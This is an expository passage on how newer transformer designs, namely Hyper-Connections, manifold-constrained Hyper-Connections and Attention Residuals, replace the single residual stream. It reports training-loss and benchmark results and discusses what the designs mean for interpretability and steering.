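*Hyper-Connections* (2024) replaces the single stream with n parallel ones, x₁ to xₙ, each as wide as the original. All of them start as copies of the embedding. Each sublayer reads a weighted sum of the streams, and its output goes back to all of them with different weights:

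input = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

xᵢ ← Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ · output

The matrix A mixes the streams. Each weight has a learned constant part and a part that the model computes from the current token's vectors. Each sublayer still receives a single vector of the usual width, so the sublayers themselves need no more computation.

With two streams, this method lowered the loss of the one-billion-parameter model OLMo from 2.811 to 2.802, and a slightly different version lowered it to 2.792. Two other methods that widen the stream, AltUp and ResiDual, did slightly worse than the ordinary model, so widening the stream is not enough by itself to improve the model.

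*mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hyper-Connections become unstable in large models. The matrix A multiplies the streams at every sublayer, so small amplifications compound. If each sublayer enlarged a signal by 14 per cent, 60 sublayers would multiply it by about 2,600. In the paper's 27-billion-parameter model, the amplification reached a factor of about 3,000, and the loss suddenly rose after about 12,000 training steps.

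Manifold-constrained Hyper-Connections (mHC) limit amplification by requiring the entries of the mixing matrix A to be non-negative and every row and column to add up to 1. With two streams, A could have the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). If a feature has size 10 in the first stream and 0 in the second, mixing leaves 9 and 1, and the total is still 10. Any product of such matrices has the same property. In practice the model only approximates the constraint, but the largest amplification still fell to about 1.6.

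With four streams, mHC lowered the loss of the 27-billion-parameter model by 0.021 compared with an ordinary residual stream. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 46.7 to 53.8 per cent, and accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU rose from 59.0 to 63.4 per cent. Training took 6.7 per cent longer.

Addition remains at the centre of this design. Chen and colleagues show that the input to any sublayer in a model with Hyper-Connections is still a weighted sum of the earlier outputs:

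input to sublayer l = Σ Mᵢₗ vᵢ, summed over all earlier outputs i

In an ordinary transformer every weight Mᵢₗ is 1, while here the weights depend on how the model writes to, mixes and reads the streams. Xie and colleagues' ablation of the original, unconstrained design suggests that this reweighting accounts for most of the benefit. Learned mixing alone lowered the loss by 0.022, and learning how to read and write as well brought the total reduction to only 0.027. With mixing alone, every sublayer writes equally to all the streams and reads their average, so it cannot choose a stream for a particular kind of information.

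### How a large model uses its four streams

DeepSeek's V4 models use mHC (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, 43 layers and four streams of 4,096 coordinates each.

A typical sublayer concentrates its reading and writing on about two of the four streams, and which two depends mostly on its depth. Streams 0 and 1 dominate reading at 32 of the 44 sublayers in the first half of the model, and streams 2 and 3 at 36 of the 42 in the second half. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether a stream specialises in something like grammar or sentiment, so there is no evidence yet that the streams divide by kind of information.

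The streams differ in content but also share a good deal. The average cosine between them after the first layer is about 0.40, compared with about 0.016 for random vectors of this size.

Zhao and colleagues then changed the mixing while the model was running. Turning it off in the first 22 layers raised perplexity by 41 per cent, compared with only 1.9 per cent for the remaining 21. In the early layers, a fixed average of each mixing matrix worked almost as well as one computed for each token, so most of the mixing's flexibility seems to go unused.

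In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested how far the streams can replace one another in an mHC model with 781 million parameters. They set two streams to zero at one layer, restored one of them, and measured how much of the damage to the model's predictions this repaired. With streams 0 and 2 removed, restoring either one repaired 75 to 81 per cent of the damage on average. With streams 1 and 3 removed, restoring stream 3 repaired 82 per cent and restoring stream 1 repaired 67 per cent. Restoring one stream should have repaired much less if each held information of its own.

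Developers are trying to get more out of parallel streams. *xHC* (2026) reports that mHC gains little from having more than four streams. The xHC design keeps 16 streams and updates four at a time, and it scored 4.0 points higher than mHC on average in an 18-billion-parameter model. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) comes closer to what the critics of addition wanted, because it trains different streams for different objectives instead of leaving them to specialise on their own.

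### Choosing among earlier outputs

Attention Residuals, which Chen and colleagues developed at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, let each sublayer choose how much of every earlier output to use. If v₀ is the embedding and v₁, v₂ and so on are the sublayer outputs, the input to sublayer l is

hₗ = Σ αᵢₗ vᵢ

αᵢₗ = exp(wₗ · RMSNorm(vᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(wₗ · RMSNorm(vⱼ))

This is attention over layers instead of tokens. The learned vector wₗ serves as the query and is the same for every token, but the weights still vary from token to token because the outputs do. The weights add up to 1, so hₗ is a weighted average of the outputs and can't grow with depth. Training starts with every wₗ at zero, which gives all outputs equal weight. After normalisation, this equal average is the same as the ordinary sum.

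Suppose three earlier outputs are perpendicular and have length 1. In their normalised plain sum, each has a relative size of 0.58. If a sublayer instead gives them weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the first has a relative size of 0.98 and the others 0.12 each. The weighting increases the relative size of the first output without any layer having to cancel the other two.

Keeping every output takes a lot of memory in a large model. The block version therefore simply adds the outputs within each block of several sublayers and applies the learned weights only between blocks. About eight blocks give most of the benefit, so this design still relies mostly on plain addition.

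Chen and colleagues estimate that the block version matches an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much computation. They also trained two models on 1.4 trillion tokens, each with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. The model with Attention Residuals did at least as well as the other on all 15 benchmarks. It scored 44.4 on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, compared with 36.9 for the other model. The difference was smaller on MMLU, at 74.6 compared with 73.5, and both models scored 52.2 on the harder MMLU-Pro. The method adds less than 4 per cent to training time and less than 2 per cent to answering time.

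A comparison in a smaller model, with 16 layers, helps to identify where the gain comes from:

| Design | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sum | 1.766 |
| DenseFormer (a fixed learned number for each earlier output) | 1.767 |
| Learned weights, but only for the embedding and the last eight outputs | 1.764 |
| Learned weights that are the same for every token | 1.749 |
| mHC | 1.747 |
| Attention Residuals, block version | 1.746 |
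| Attention Residuals, full version | 1.737 |

DenseFormer, an earlier design, also gives each layer access to all previous outputs, but it brought no improvement. Chen and colleagues conclude that the weights need to depend on the input. Their table only partly supports this, because weights that were the same for every token still achieved more than half of the full gain. They don't explain why these weights did so much better than DenseFormer.

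Dilution can't be the whole explanation either. When each sublayer averaged only the embedding and the previous eight outputs, its input didn't grow steadily, but the model hardly improved on the ordinary sum. Access to distant layers seems to matter more, although this test also removed the outputs of those layers entirely.

In the learned weights, most sublayers rely mainly on the output just before them, but some draw on much earlier ones, and the embedding keeps some weight throughout. MLPs concentrate on recent outputs, while attention draws on a wider range. These patterns suggest that sublayers benefit from different mixtures of earlier outputs, whereas an ordinary residual stream gives attention and MLPs nearly the same mixture.

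Both designs had reached very large models by late 2026. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open 2.8-trillion-parameter model released in July, uses Attention Residuals, and that GLM-5.3-Flash uses mHC with four streams, as DeepSeek's V4 models do. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model that uses the block version of Attention Residuals.

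### Different weights for different coordinates

Attention Residuals multiply each earlier sublayer's whole output by a single weight. If one MLP writes both whether a word is a noun and what its sentiment is, a later sublayer can't increase the weight on one without increasing it on the other. If different kinds of information need different treatment, a model should do better when it can weight parts of the vector separately.

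Chen and colleagues divided the coordinates into 16 groups with separate weights, which raised the loss of the block version from 1.746 to 1.752. They concluded that when a layer's output is relevant, "it is relevant as a whole".

Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention Residuals*, found a small benefit from using fewer groups. The table shows validation loss for models of three sizes, with four or eight groups depending on the model:

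| Parameters | Ordinary sum | Hyper-Connections | One weight per output | 4 or 8 groups | 16 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.031 | 2.999 | 2.970 | 2.969 | 2.996 |
| 350 million | 2.997 | 2.931 | 2.876 | 2.848 | 2.895 |
| 1 billion | 2.894 | 2.807 | 2.759 | 2.754 | 2.825 |

Letting the model weight whole outputs lowered the loss by 0.06 to 0.13. Splitting the coordinates into a few groups lowered it by at most another 0.03, and splitting them into 16 groups gave a higher loss than using a single weight per output. On a second collection of texts, a single weight did worse than the ordinary sum in the largest model, while several groups kept their advantage. But those runs started from random queries instead of zeros, which Chen and colleagues warn can make training unstable.

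Among large-scale designs, these experiments come closest to testing the objection directly. A group of coordinates has no meaning at the start of training, but separate weights encourage the model to put information that needs the same layers into the same group. Luo and colleagues found that the groups did come to weight earlier layers differently. The improvement was modest, which suggests that Attention Residuals help mainly by weighting earlier layers better, and that separating kinds of information adds little.

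### Interpreting models without a single stream

These architectures make some parts of a model easier to inspect. With Attention Residuals, a researcher can see directly how much sublayer 50 draws on sublayer 18. In an ordinary transformer, the researcher has to infer this from the weight matrices or from experiments.

However, a weight between two layers is harder to interpret than a weight between two words. If an attention head links "it" to "dog", a reader can guess the link's purpose. A strong link between sublayers 50 and 18 is hard to interpret without first working out what sublayer 18's output represents.

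The more serious worry is losing a bottleneck. In an ordinary transformer, everything that earlier layers pass on at a token goes through one vector, so researchers know where to look for it. The 48-billion-parameter model with Attention Residuals has up to ten such vectors for each token, one for the embedding and one for each of nine blocks. To erase part-of-speech information, researchers would have to remove it from all of them.

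Steering also works differently in a model with full Attention Residuals. In an ordinary residual stream, an added vector stays until a later sublayer cancels it. With full Attention Residuals, a vector added only to one sublayer's input never reaches the next sublayer directly. Adding it to a stored output works better, but each later sublayer then scales it by a different weight, and adding the vector can change those weights.

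Parallel streams are a milder complication. Peng and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream, but the four streams of V4-Flash can be joined into one vector of 16,384 numbers. Linear probes still work on that vector, and each sublayer still adds its output to it. The streams mix between sublayers, which makes a contribution harder to follow, but they mix little in the second half of V4-Flash.

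It would be risky for interpretability research to depend on the architecture staying the same, and methods that work on several streams may also be useful for later architectures. Researchers still need to untangle sums in these designs, because a single MLP output can contain many overlapping features, and applying a learned weight to the whole output doesn't change how they overlap.
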